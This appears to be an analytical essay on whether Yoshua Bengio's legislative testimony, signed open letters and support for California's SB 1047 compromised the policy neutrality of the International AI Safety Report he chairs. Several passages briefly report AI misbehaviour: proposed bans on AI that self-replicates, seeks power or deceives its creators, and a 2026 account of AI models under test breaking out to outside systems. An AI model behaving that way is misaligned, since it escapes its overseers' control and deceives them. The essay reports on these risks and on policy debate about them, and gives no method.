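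Bengio wrote that all the academic work he knew of on the subject pointed to catastrophic outcomes being "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". This was his most awkward sentence for a newly appointed Chair, more so than anything he wrote about policy, because the UK had just commissioned him to find out what the research on such questions showed. He qualified the claim, writing that there was a limit to how confident anyone could be about dangers that no one had reproduced in a laboratory. He also linked to his own collection of opposing arguments and said he would like to be convinced by them. Still, he had given legislators his reading of the literature before the Report's writers had delivered theirs, which is good evidence of an intellectual commitment.

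The title page lists his university, his post at Mila and his Turing Award, but nothing in the statement mentions that he was chairing the Report. Mila and the UK government had both announced the appointment, so he was not hiding it. One could see the omission as a proper separation of roles, since he did not use the office to add weight to his proposals. One could also object that senators should have known he was about to oversee an official review of the same risks. The likeliest explanation may be that he or his staff reused the credentials from his July testimony, which are word for word the same.

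### What changed after the appointment

| Subject | July 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of human-level AI | A few years to a couple of decades | A few years to a few decades |
| Proof of safety | Independent audits; a ban on powerful systems "not convincingly safe" | Developers must show safety before full training and deployment |
| Power to stop a system | Criminal law against dangerous systems | Regulator can halt development and trigger an off-switch |
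| Registration | Above a threshold of computing power, with licences | The same basis, with monitoring and authorisation |
| Open release | Only licensed organisations get access to the most capable models | A regulator decides |
| International rules | A treaty and a UN agency; trade barriers as pressure | Agreements as soon as possible; perhaps no AI supplies for non-signatories |
| Public-interest laboratories | A secure network, ideally nonprofit and non-governmental | Several government-funded nonprofit frontier laboratories |
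| Verified social media accounts, labels on AI content, limits on biotechnology data | Yes | Not mentioned |

Bengio's main policy proposals became firmer after his appointment. He had made earlier versions of almost every proposal in his December statement in July, when he offered about a dozen options, including audits and documentation. In December his leading demand was that companies carry the burden of proof, and he added an off-switch for the regulator. His timeline changed too little to mean much, since he had also told the July hearing that human-level AI might be "a few years or decades" away.

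The differences have ordinary explanations. The July hearing covered AI regulation in general, including elections and fraud, so it made sense for him to discuss social media accounts there, while the December forum was about catastrophic risk. By December, Biden had also issued his executive order, which Bengio could build on. Nothing in either document suggests that becoming Chair changed what he wanted governments to do.

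His proposal for laboratories changed the most. In July he described a network for research on countermeasures, led by neutral organisations independent of governments and companies. In December he asked governments to fund laboratories that would work at the frontier themselves. This request was the one most clearly connected to his institution's interests, because he directed Mila, a nonprofit AI institute that already received Canadian federal money. But he had argued for nonprofit research before anyone offered him the chair, and he did not suggest Mila for the role, so the connection is weak evidence that self-interest shaped his advice.

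### Evidence to other legislatures

Bengio next testified to a legislature on 5 February 2024, four days after the UK government published the Report's rules. He appeared before the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*Evidence*, 2024), which was studying Bill C-27, a bill that included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The committee's chair introduced him as scientific director of Mila. In his opening statement, Bengio listed international forums where he had recently given his views, including the US Senate and the Bletchley summit, but did not mention that he chaired the Report (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*).

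Bengio broadly backed the bill and urged members to pass it quickly, arguing that an imperfect law was better than none. He wanted a register of advanced systems to start at once, and he repeated his December demand that developers demonstrate a system's safety before they finish training it. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, replied that Parliament typically takes five to ten years to return to a subject, so a flawed law could last a long time. Another member, Jean-Denis Garon, asked whether Bengio was proposing something like drug approval. Bengio said he was, adding that society already expects the same of people who build bridges and trains (openparliament.ca).

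Bengio thus supported a particular Canadian bill while chairing the report, six months before he backed SB 1047 in California. He had already cited the same legislation as an example of a flexible framework in his July 2023 testimony. The Canadian bill never became law.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a personal essay from mid-2024, Bengio cited his seven months of chairing the Report as part of his background and described the Report as illustrating a wide range of views. The following year, he mentioned the chairmanship to legislators.

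On 27 May 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee held an informational hearing on AI risks. The committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) described the purpose as exploring how to reduce those risks at a time when federal efforts to regulate AI were in retreat. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, opened it by attacking a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

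The title page of *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's slides for that hearing, lists "Chair of International AI Safety Report" among his credentials. He used two charts from the Report and added a forecast, based on work by the evaluator METR, that AI agents would reach human level within five years. In his closing slides, he asked for transparency about safety practices, mandatory liability insurance, outside evaluation of risks and protection for whistleblowers. He also called for more investment in trustworthy AI and named Scientist AI as the example, a week before he launched LawZero to pursue it. The final slide ended with the Report's conclusion that much depends on how societies and governments act.

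Bengio labelled the material he took from the Report, so a careful reader can tell it apart from his own requests. But he didn't state on the slides that the requests were his alone. A legislator would have seen the Chair of an official review present its charts, ask for new legal duties and then return to the review at the end. Narayanan, the sceptic who is a senior adviser to the second edition, also testified that morning and recommended rules for automated decision systems. Scientists involved in the Report normally give policy advice, but only Bengio could cite the position of Chair.

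He appeared before two Canadian parliamentary committees in March 2026. The first was the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, on 12 March. Its *Evidence* (2026) lists him as appearing "as an individual", and Senator Rosemary Moodie introduced him by his posts at the university, LawZero and Mila. Bengio brought up the Report himself. He called for national laws and international treaties, then divided his own work into a scientific side, such as LawZero, and a "policy side", which included the Report. He then described the Report's purpose as a shared scientific understanding, but "policy side" is still a careless label for a policy-neutral review.

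On 23 March he told the House industry committee that he was scientific director of LawZero and co-chair of the UN panel, but he did not mention the Report in his opening remarks. When a member asked about jobs, he said he had chaired an international panel whose report had a section on labour. He said economists disagreed because some expected AI progress to flatten and others expected it to continue. Within a few sentences he gave his own opinion, marked with "I think", that governments should prepare for AI to replace a very large share of jobs within five years (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026).

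His requests that day were milder than those of December 2023. He wanted companies to be open about how they manage risk and to show that their systems would not cause harms that scientists could anticipate. "That is all", he told the committee, and he pointed to laws in California, New York and the EU as models. He still put the burden of proof on developers, but he no longer mentioned an off-switch. Michael Geist, a law professor who testified beside him, was more cautious about legislation and warned against "panic-driven policies".

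### Whether governments accepted his advocacy by choosing him

A defender of Bengio can argue that governments knew his opinions when they picked him, and it is hard to believe that they didn't. By November 2023 he had signed two prominent statements and given a Senate committee a detailed legislative programme. In that testimony he also praised the UK's AI taskforce as a good example of how to start. In September the British technology news site UKTN (2023) quoted him in its coverage of the same taskforce, complaining that there was "not nearly enough investment into protecting the public". Governments could have looked for a chair with no public position, although few researchers of his standing had stayed silent that year.

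This argument shows that he did not get the post by concealing his views, but it is weaker evidence that the governments behind the Report consented to his advocacy. Only the UK had commissioned him. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which announced his appointment, describes him as a Turing Award winner and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, and does not mention his campaigning. It also says that a diverse group of academics will support him. The governments may have accepted a chair with strong opinions because they expected this group and the Report's policy neutrality to limit the influence of those opinions. They also could not have consented in 2023 to interests he acquired later, such as LawZero.

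Bengio had already taken his opinions to legislators when he was appointed, so the UK knew about his advocacy as well as his beliefs. An employer who hires a well-known campaigner may still reasonably expect the campaigning to stop, and that expectation fits the InterAcademy Council's advice to the IPCC's leaders. But there is no public record of anyone asking Bengio to stop.

The UK could also have objected early on. The rules it published eight weeks after the December statement did not restrict his outside advocacy, and it later kept him on for two full editions. It is therefore difficult to claim that he broke the terms of his appointment by continuing to advise legislatures, although the lack of an objection does not mean the UK approved, and officials may never have discussed the issue.

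The objection has more force where he used the office itself. It barely applies to the December statement, which relied on credentials he had held for years, but applies much more to the California slides, where he invoked the authority of a policy-neutral review alongside requests that fell outside its remit. He could have given his title and added a sentence saying that the recommendations were his own. Omitting the title would not have solved the problem, because legislators have good reason to want to know that a witness runs an official assessment of the subject.

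## Open letters and joint statements signed while chair

Apart from the letters on SB 1047, Bengio signed at least ten joint letters and statements between March 2024 and October 2026. Eight call for a type of policy, one supports a named bill, and one is mainly a list of principles. The count excludes texts he wrote alone and appeals from just before his appointment, such as the treaty letter in Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*.

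### Risks and principles

In May 2023, before he became Chair, Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He seems to have signed nothing since becoming Chair that only describes a danger, without recommending a policy. Such a statement is the easiest kind to reconcile with policy neutrality, because it leaves governments to decide what to do. But the Chair has asked the Report's writers to assess how serious the danger is, and a writer who doubts that AI could cause extinction would know that the person with the final say had already called preventing it a global priority.

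Bengio co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration of 22 September 2024 with Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, after a meeting at UN headquarters. According to Mila, 21 researchers and policy experts signed it, including James Manyika of Google and Francesca Rossi of IBM. The declaration set out ten principles, including open research, a wider range of participants, and attention to present harms as well as future ones. Its closest approach to a policy demand was support for efforts by the UN and others to develop evidence-based rules, and few of the governments behind the Report would have objected to any of its principles.

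### Calls for a type of policy

Bengio's most regular platform has been the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that usually end in a joint statement. He is a signatory and also co-founded the series, convening the first meeting in October 2023 with Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

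The Beijing meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024, less than six weeks after the UK published the Report's neutrality rule. The signatories wanted governments to ban AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power, or deceive its creators. They also wanted a ban on systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day they took these "red lines" to senior Chinese officials.

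In Venice that September, the group asked for international agreements on AI emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and more research on verifying those guarantees. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 called for mandatory safety evaluations and for red lines that an international body could help verify. It also backed AI that is "safe by design", weeks after Bengio launched LawZero to build roughly that kind of AI. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists him among the Shanghai signatories, though its account of the meeting does not name him among the prominent attendees.

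He was in London for the fifth meeting in 2026. The signatories warned that groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They asked states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and to commit to working together to prevent them. They also set priorities for governments, such as protecting critical infrastructure.

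These statements are aimed at the same officials as the Report. FAR.AI, the research organisation that sponsored the Safe AI Forum, published a notice of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). It includes a quotation crediting IDAIS statements as a "credible source of references" for many governments writing policy, including China's. The praise appears in an organiser's own publicity, so it proves little about influence, but the statements are clearly meant to influence governments. In the same year, an official could receive both the Report, which makes no recommendations, and a list of recommendations signed by its Chair.

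On 4 June 2024, two and a half weeks after the interim edition, Bengio endorsed an appeal by 13 current and former employees of AI companies. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) argued that staff should stay free to take their concerns to the public until an adequate process for reporting them exists. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only outside endorsers were Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The demand was modest and concerned how companies treat their staff, so it was further from the Report's subject than the red lines were.

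Bengio signed another call for red lines, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which was launched on 22 September 2025. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised it with Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The call urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. The organisers offered examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but did not ask signatories to endorse any particular limit. Maria Ressa, who also signed, announced the call at the UN. She and Bengio now co-chair the UN's scientific panel, which does not prescribe policy, and were elected less than six months after signing this policy demand.

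A month later he signed a much more drastic statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement and was by then a backer of LawZero, reported almost 65,000 signatures within weeks.

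The letter of 13 October 2026 followed the summer's security breaches, in which AI models under test had broken into outside systems. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which had 420 signatories, recommended that anyone developing or testing models capable of hacking keep them off the internet by default. It also called for an international body to set standards for safer ways of connecting such models, and to record every containment failure and eventually make it public. It accepted that the breaches could be seen either as evidence of poorly aligned AI or as plain security lapses. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, told the news site BetaKit that the drafters had first consulted people in both fields (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

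It is hard to make demands like these while holding a neutral office, because the Report's backers disagree about them. Four days before the October letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). But Canada's AI minister had recently suggested an international board with some of the powers the signatories wanted. The EU nominates an expert to the Report's advisory panel, so Bengio had publicly taken a side on a question that divides the governments and institutions he serves.

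### Support for a named bill

On 17 April 2025 Bengio signed a letter, published by the AI policy nonprofit Fathom (2025), to California's lawmakers in support of Senate Bill 813. The bill would have let the state's attorney general accredit independent organisations to write and apply safety standards for AI. Developers who chose to take part would have gained some legal protection.

Endorsing a bill is the clearest form of what Pielke calls issue advocacy, because legislators have to vote for or against a particular text. The signatories admitted that they might disagree about other policies, but they ranked SB 813 above the alternatives, calling it "the most responsive, well-designed model yet". The Report, by contrast, describes such models without choosing between them.

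In another respect, supporting a bill is less troublesome than supporting a global demand. SB 813 concerned one US state, and Bengio could support it without taking a new position on how dangerous AI is. A reader who thinks voluntary standards are a bad idea can disagree with him about the bill and still trust his account of the evidence. That is harder with a call to prohibit superintelligence, which makes little sense unless one already accepts a particular view of the risk.

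### The titles beside his name

The job title that organisers print beside Bengio's signature is a rough test of whether he used the chairmanship to support a cause. Listing him as chair identifies him, as a university post would, but it may also suggest that an official review supports the demand.

| Date | Letter or statement | Organiser | Title beside Bengio's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 March 2024 | IDAIS Beijing | Safe AI Forum with the Beijing Academy of AI | Chairmanship included, in a later biography |
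| 4 June 2024 | Right to warn | Current and former AI company staff | None |
| 5–8 September 2024 | IDAIS Venice | Safe AI Forum with the Berggruen Institute | Chairmanship included, in a later biography |
| 22 September 2024 | Manhattan Declaration | Bengio and Nelson | Full Professor, Université de Montréal; Scientific Director, Mila; Canada CIFAR AI Chair |
| 17 April 2025 | Letter on SB 813 | Fathom | Université de Montréal; Mila-Québec |
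| 22–25 July 2025 | IDAIS Shanghai | Safe AI Forum with two Shanghai institutes | Chairmanship included, in a shared biography |
| **22 September 2025** | **Call for red lines** | **French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a Berkeley centre** | **Chair, International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI**, with his posts at LawZero, Mila and the university |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Unconfirmed |
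| Reported 3 June 2026 | IDAIS London | Safe AI Forum with an Oxford institute | Unconfirmed |
| 13 October 2026 | Letter on AI and cybersecurity | Academic researchers | The letter's format gives only university and country |

The IDAIS entries don't show what title Bengio approved when he signed the statements. IDAIS prints the same biography, which names him as Chair of the Report, under every statement he signed, up to the Shanghai one. These include the statement of 31 October 2023, when he was not yet Chair. The biography also calls him Mila's scientific adviser, but the Manhattan Declaration still listed him as Mila's scientific director in September 2024, the month of the Venice meeting. The biography must therefore have been written or updated later. Still, anyone who looks up the statements now will see the Chair of the Report among the names.

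The call for red lines is the clearest case of Bengio's chairmanship appearing beside a policy demand. His entry in the list of signatories gives the Report's old name, from the interim edition. It also includes LawZero, so somebody compiled it after June 2025 without correcting the name. The chairmanship may have been added after the launch. The list has grown since then from more than 200 prominent people to more than 300, and the launch announcement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), introduced him only as a Turing Award laureate.

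Sören Mindermann also signed the call, as "Scientific Lead" of the International AI Safety Report. Because two senior figures were identified by their roles in the Report, a reader could easily think that the Report itself supported the call. The climate scientist Jean Jouzel also signed with an IPCC title, but the organisers marked it as a former post. The UK government, the secretariat or Bengio himself could have asked the organisers to remove Bengio's and Mindermann's current titles.

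The SB 813 letter easily passes the test. Its organisers identified him by the same two institutions that the extinction statement had used in 2023. Less than six weeks later, he listed the chairmanship on his slides for a hearing in the same legislature, which suggests he had no settled practice for when to use it.

Omitting Bengio's title as chair can also keep relevant information from readers. The Manhattan Declaration cited the interim edition of the Report among the developments that showed the need for a shared understanding of AI. Bengio led that review, but the declaration did not disclose this beside his name. Benjamin Prud'homme, a Mila vice-president whom the second edition lists in its secretariat, also signed with no mention of the Report beside his name. A note such as "Bengio chairs the Report cited here" would have disclosed the connection without suggesting that the Report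 endorsed the declaration.

### What the press added

Omitting the chairmanship would achieve little if journalists routinely added it, but those covering the letters mostly seem to have described Bengio in other ways. Reuters called him an AI pioneer in its article on the October 2026 letter and did not mention that he chaired the Report. The article by Riehl carried a photograph captioned "LawZero and Mila founder Yoshua Bengio". eWeek's article on the red lines, *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, introduced him as the most-cited living scientist. He was famous before he became chair, and newspaper readers are more likely to know about the Turing Award than about the Report.

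Bengio's role as chair and his personal opinions do get mixed when a journalist interviews him about the Report. In Transformer's *The ball is in policymakers' hands* (2026), one sentence begins with the second edition's finding that companies had made more safety commitments over the past year and ends with Bengio's view that efforts to reduce the risks are lagging. The interviewer attributes each part correctly, but a busy reader could think the Report had reached both conclusions.

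The International AI Safety Report's own press release for its second edition also mixes his roles, introducing Bengio in one sentence as Chair and as scientific director of LawZero. Listing both posts is honest, but it lets journalists link the review to an organisation with its own agenda. Omitting the chairmanship from a letter therefore helps keep the roles separate for casual readers, but much less so for officials in the countries that back the Report, who already know he chairs it.

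### Whether he should have signed

Scientists who agree to lead a review keep their right to speak as citizens, and the Report's rules did not ask Bengio to give it up. He had signed prominent appeals in 2023, so if he had stopped once he became Chair, people could have inferred that he had changed his mind or that the UK had told him to keep quiet. His signature also did some good that others could not easily have done, because the OpenAI employees who withheld their names in June 2024 needed well-known people to vouch for their concerns, and few people in the field were better known than Bengio.

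Bengio is also unlikely to agree readily to stop speaking out, because he thinks he started years too late. In an open letter that Transformer published on 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) told the researchers he had trained that he had long played down colleagues' warnings. He wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning" and believed whatever let him carry on with the work he loved. Since his views were already public, readers could learn little about his leanings from a signature that they could not have learned elsewhere.

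The first argument against signing is that some readers cannot separate the person from the office. A government that opposes binding limits has some reason to wonder whether a Chair who signed a call for them will be fair to evidence on the other side. He may be fair, but a delegate who sees only the finished edition can't check how he handled the drafts. The InterAcademy Council worried about the same confusion among the IPCC's audiences. Coverage of the October 2026 letter is some evidence that newspapers don't always make that mistake. Hinton and Russell signed many of the same texts, but this was less of a problem for them because, as senior advisers, they have no final say over the Report.

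The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter asking AI companies to admit independent evaluators, states that everyone signed "in their personal capacity" and that affiliations are for identification only. Russell and Narayanan, both senior advisers to the Report's second edition, signed it. The same statement on the call for red lines would have made the mention of Bengio's chairmanship much less misleading.

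Such a label would not resolve the difficulty with the superintelligence statement, which calls for the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe. The statement doesn't specify who would determine this, but governments would naturally turn to the Report, which they commissioned to describe what scientists agree on. Bengio would then have the final say over a document that could help to end, or prolong, a ban he had campaigned for. He could still give his views as one expert among others, but someone else should decide the wording of any passage on whether that consensus exists.

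## Support for California's SB 1047

Bengio backed California's Senate Bill 1047 from its introduction in February 2024 until the governor vetoed it that September. The Report's interim edition came out in the middle of this period, and work on the first full edition continued until 5 December. This is the hardest case for the Report's policy neutrality, because its Chair took a side on a pending bill while an edition was still in draft.

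### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill to cover only very large models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or who spent more than $10 million retraining such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations. A RAND Corporation researcher told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would qualify.

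Most of a developer's duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from an AI acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would have been a serious crime. Developers would not have been responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

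Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model for dangers. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have barred the release of a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

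The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just above the threshold, that meant about $10 million and then $30 million, plus any damages. The developer would not have been automatically liable for a disaster, because much depended on whether it had taken reasonable care. To judge this, a court could have compared its safety protocol with those of similar companies.

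SB 1047 was much weaker than what Bengio had asked the US Senate for in December 2023, which was that developers demonstrate safety before fully training a dangerous system. Under the bill, developers would not have needed a licence or permission, and they would have made the first assessment of the risk themselves.

### Who opposed it

The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. In a commentary for Fortune, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict. She wrote that a compulsory "kill switch" would scare programmers away from open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Students and academics, she wrote, would suffer because they depend on these models. She also called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and said the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

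Li's point about the kill switch was out of date. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, explained that developers would have to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled.

Her point about liability was stronger. A developer still had to consider what others might do by retraining its model, and even the committee, which favoured the bill, doubted that this was feasible. It noted that others could retrain a model using almost a third of the computing power of its original training before responsibility passed to them, while OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples could begin to change a model's behaviour. Legislators later softened the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" but kept the threshold for retraining.

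Li's company, World Labs, had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, according to TIME. This financial tie doesn't make her arguments wrong, but it comes closer to the IPCC's definition of a conflict of interest than anything publicly known about Bengio's position in August 2024.

Google, Meta and the open-source organisation Mozilla also opposed the bill. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an industry-backed coalition objected mainly that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly rebuked the bill's supporters, according to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*.

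Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047 on 15 August. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, wrote that the bill had "very little public safety benefit" (Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024)). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", as KQED reported.

Four days later Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo wrote to the speaker of the state assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They acknowledged that recent amendments had improved the bill, and they liked its protections for whistleblowers. But they argued that regulating AI was a job for the federal government and that the bill would discourage open release. They also described AI safety as an unsolved technical problem, because the standards and tests companies would need to comply were "significantly underdeveloped".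 They believed there was not enough evidence to justify such a restrictive law.

Two members of Congress opposed the bill, which Bengio supported, partly because they thought scientists knew too little about these risks. Of their objections, this one bears most directly on Bengio, because the governments behind the Report had asked him to establish what scientists knew about the risks and how well anyone could test for them.

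### What Bengio did

Bengio first supported SB 1047 in February, six months before his better-known interventions. He called the bill "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators" in the press release with which Senator Scott Wiener's office launched it, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The UK published the Report's neutrality rule the same month.

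On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, signed a letter to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They stressed how much the bill left out, including licensing and strict liability, and wrote that weakening its basic measures would be a historic mistake. They rejected the claim that companies would leave California, since the bill covered any developer doing business there, wherever it was based.

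The letter's most important claim was a reply to investors who had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. The four professors wrote that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but that they could "say confidently that these risks are probable and significant enough" to require safety testing. They cited no studies and instead described themselves as some of the experts who understood AI systems best. That is normal for a two-page political letter, but it meant they were asking legislators to rely on their authority.

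Bengio alone wrote *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), a Fortune article published on 15 August that answered Li by name. He argued that rules for potentially dangerous products were common sense and that the cost threshold spared small companies. He also argued that turning voluntary promises into legal duties would keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage to careless ones. He agreed with Li that a federal law would be better, but he thought Congress was too gridlocked to pass one.

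Bengio replied that people were already using one open-source model to produce child sexual abuse images at a massive scale, and that its developer could never recall it. He pointed out that the shutdown duty didn't apply to copies outside a developer's control. But he conceded that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of the day. So he agreed with Li that the law would make some open releases harder, but disagreed that this was bad.

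The article is less convincing where Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments of risk, then wrote that society could not let corporations "grade their own homework". The bill's yearly audits would have helped reconcile these statements, but he didn't mention them.

On the day the article appeared, an Assembly committee passed the bill with significant amendments. The AI company Anthropic had asked for several changes, including the removal of a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The final text does not include the division. If the 7 August version was the bare minimum, the version that reached Newsom fell below it, yet Bengio remained a listed supporter. In his article, he had also welcomed further amendments to address industry's concerns. "Bare minimum" is best understood as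 a campaign phrase, and the Assembly committee had used it to describe the bill in June.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, its sponsors listed Bengio among the experts available for interviews. One sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement he had signed in 2023. The sponsors' joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), gave journalists an address at the Center for contacting him.

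| Date in 2024 | Text | Description of Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| February | Wiener's press release introducing the bill | One of the two most highly cited machine learning researchers; Turing Award winner |
| 7 August | Letter to California's leaders | Professor of Computer Science at Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner |
| August | TIME's article about the letter | Turing Award winner; one of the "godfathers of AI" |
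| 15 August | Article in Fortune | Professor at the University of Montreal; scientific director at Mila; Turing Award winner |
| 29 September | Sponsors' press release | The same words as in the letter |
| 29 September | Wiener's response to the veto | One of the two most cited AI researchers; a "godfather" of AI |

None of these texts mentioned the Report. In his article, Bengio cited the safety commitments companies had made at the Seoul summit in May but did not mention the Report's interim edition, which the UK had published for the same summit.

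Fortune did disclose a different connection, stating in a note under the article that Wiener's office had "facilitated" it. This could mean little more than an aide passing the text to an editor, and politicians often help their supporters in this way. Still, it means Bengio was part of the campaign, not just a scientist who gave his opinion when a reporter called.

### The veto and the later law

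The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, with a final Senate vote of 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when people used them for basic tasks.

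Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two objections are compatible if what matters is how people use a system rather than how much computing power went into it. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener called the suggestion that SB 1047 lacked such evidence "patently absurd" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

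Newsom also announced that a group of researchers led by Li would advise on future rules (Fortune, 2024). The group's recommendations led to Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which the legislature passed in September 2025 and Newsom signed. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*). Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee). The law has been in force since January 2026.

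### Whether his support breached neutrality

The case that Bengio breached neutrality rests on the purpose of the rule. Governments that disagree about regulation can share one report only if they trust it not to favour anyone's policy. The Chair has the final say on that report, including on disputes within the Expert Advisory Panel. In August 2024, Bengio publicly told California's leaders that the risks were probable and serious enough to justify a law, a question on which panel members might disagree. A member who shared Lofgren's doubts about the evidence would then have had to take them to someone who had just campaigned against that position. On this view, the neutrality rule achieves little unless it covers the Chair as well as the report.

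The argument is a good criticism of the arrangement but a weak case that Bengio broke a rule. The neutrality rule applies to "Reports", and the same document names the Chair where the UK government wanted to give him duties or powers. When the government published the rules, it said that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them. The InterAcademy Council had warned the IPCC's leaders about advocacy in 2010, but the UK did not include that advice in its rules. Bengio could not have known from the rules that he had to stay out of a legislative debate.

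A government can easily write a rule against incompatible activities, and SB 1047 included one. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, and would have barred its members from any action or occupation, "whether gainful or not", that was incompatible with their duties. The bill Bengio supported therefore set stricter standards of conduct for its own board than any published rule set for him. A similar sentence in the UK's rules would have given his critics a real case, though they would still have had to show that campaigning was incompatible with chairing a scientific review.

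The requirement that the Report evaluate evidence with "objectivity and impartiality" bears more directly on the Chair, since people do the evaluating, but it governs how they treat the evidence. A scientist can believe that a bill is necessary and still describe the opposing research fairly. Bengio's support for SB 1047 gives readers a reason to check whether he did so, but it doesn't show that he failed to.

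The timing also weakens the charge that Bengio used the Report to help SB 1047. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, four months after the veto, so only the interim edition could have helped the bill pass. Bengio was overseeing that edition when he first endorsed the bill in February 2024, and it came out on 17 May, the same month the state senate passed the bill and more than three months before the final votes. But neither he nor the sponsors cited it in the letter, the article or the press releases.

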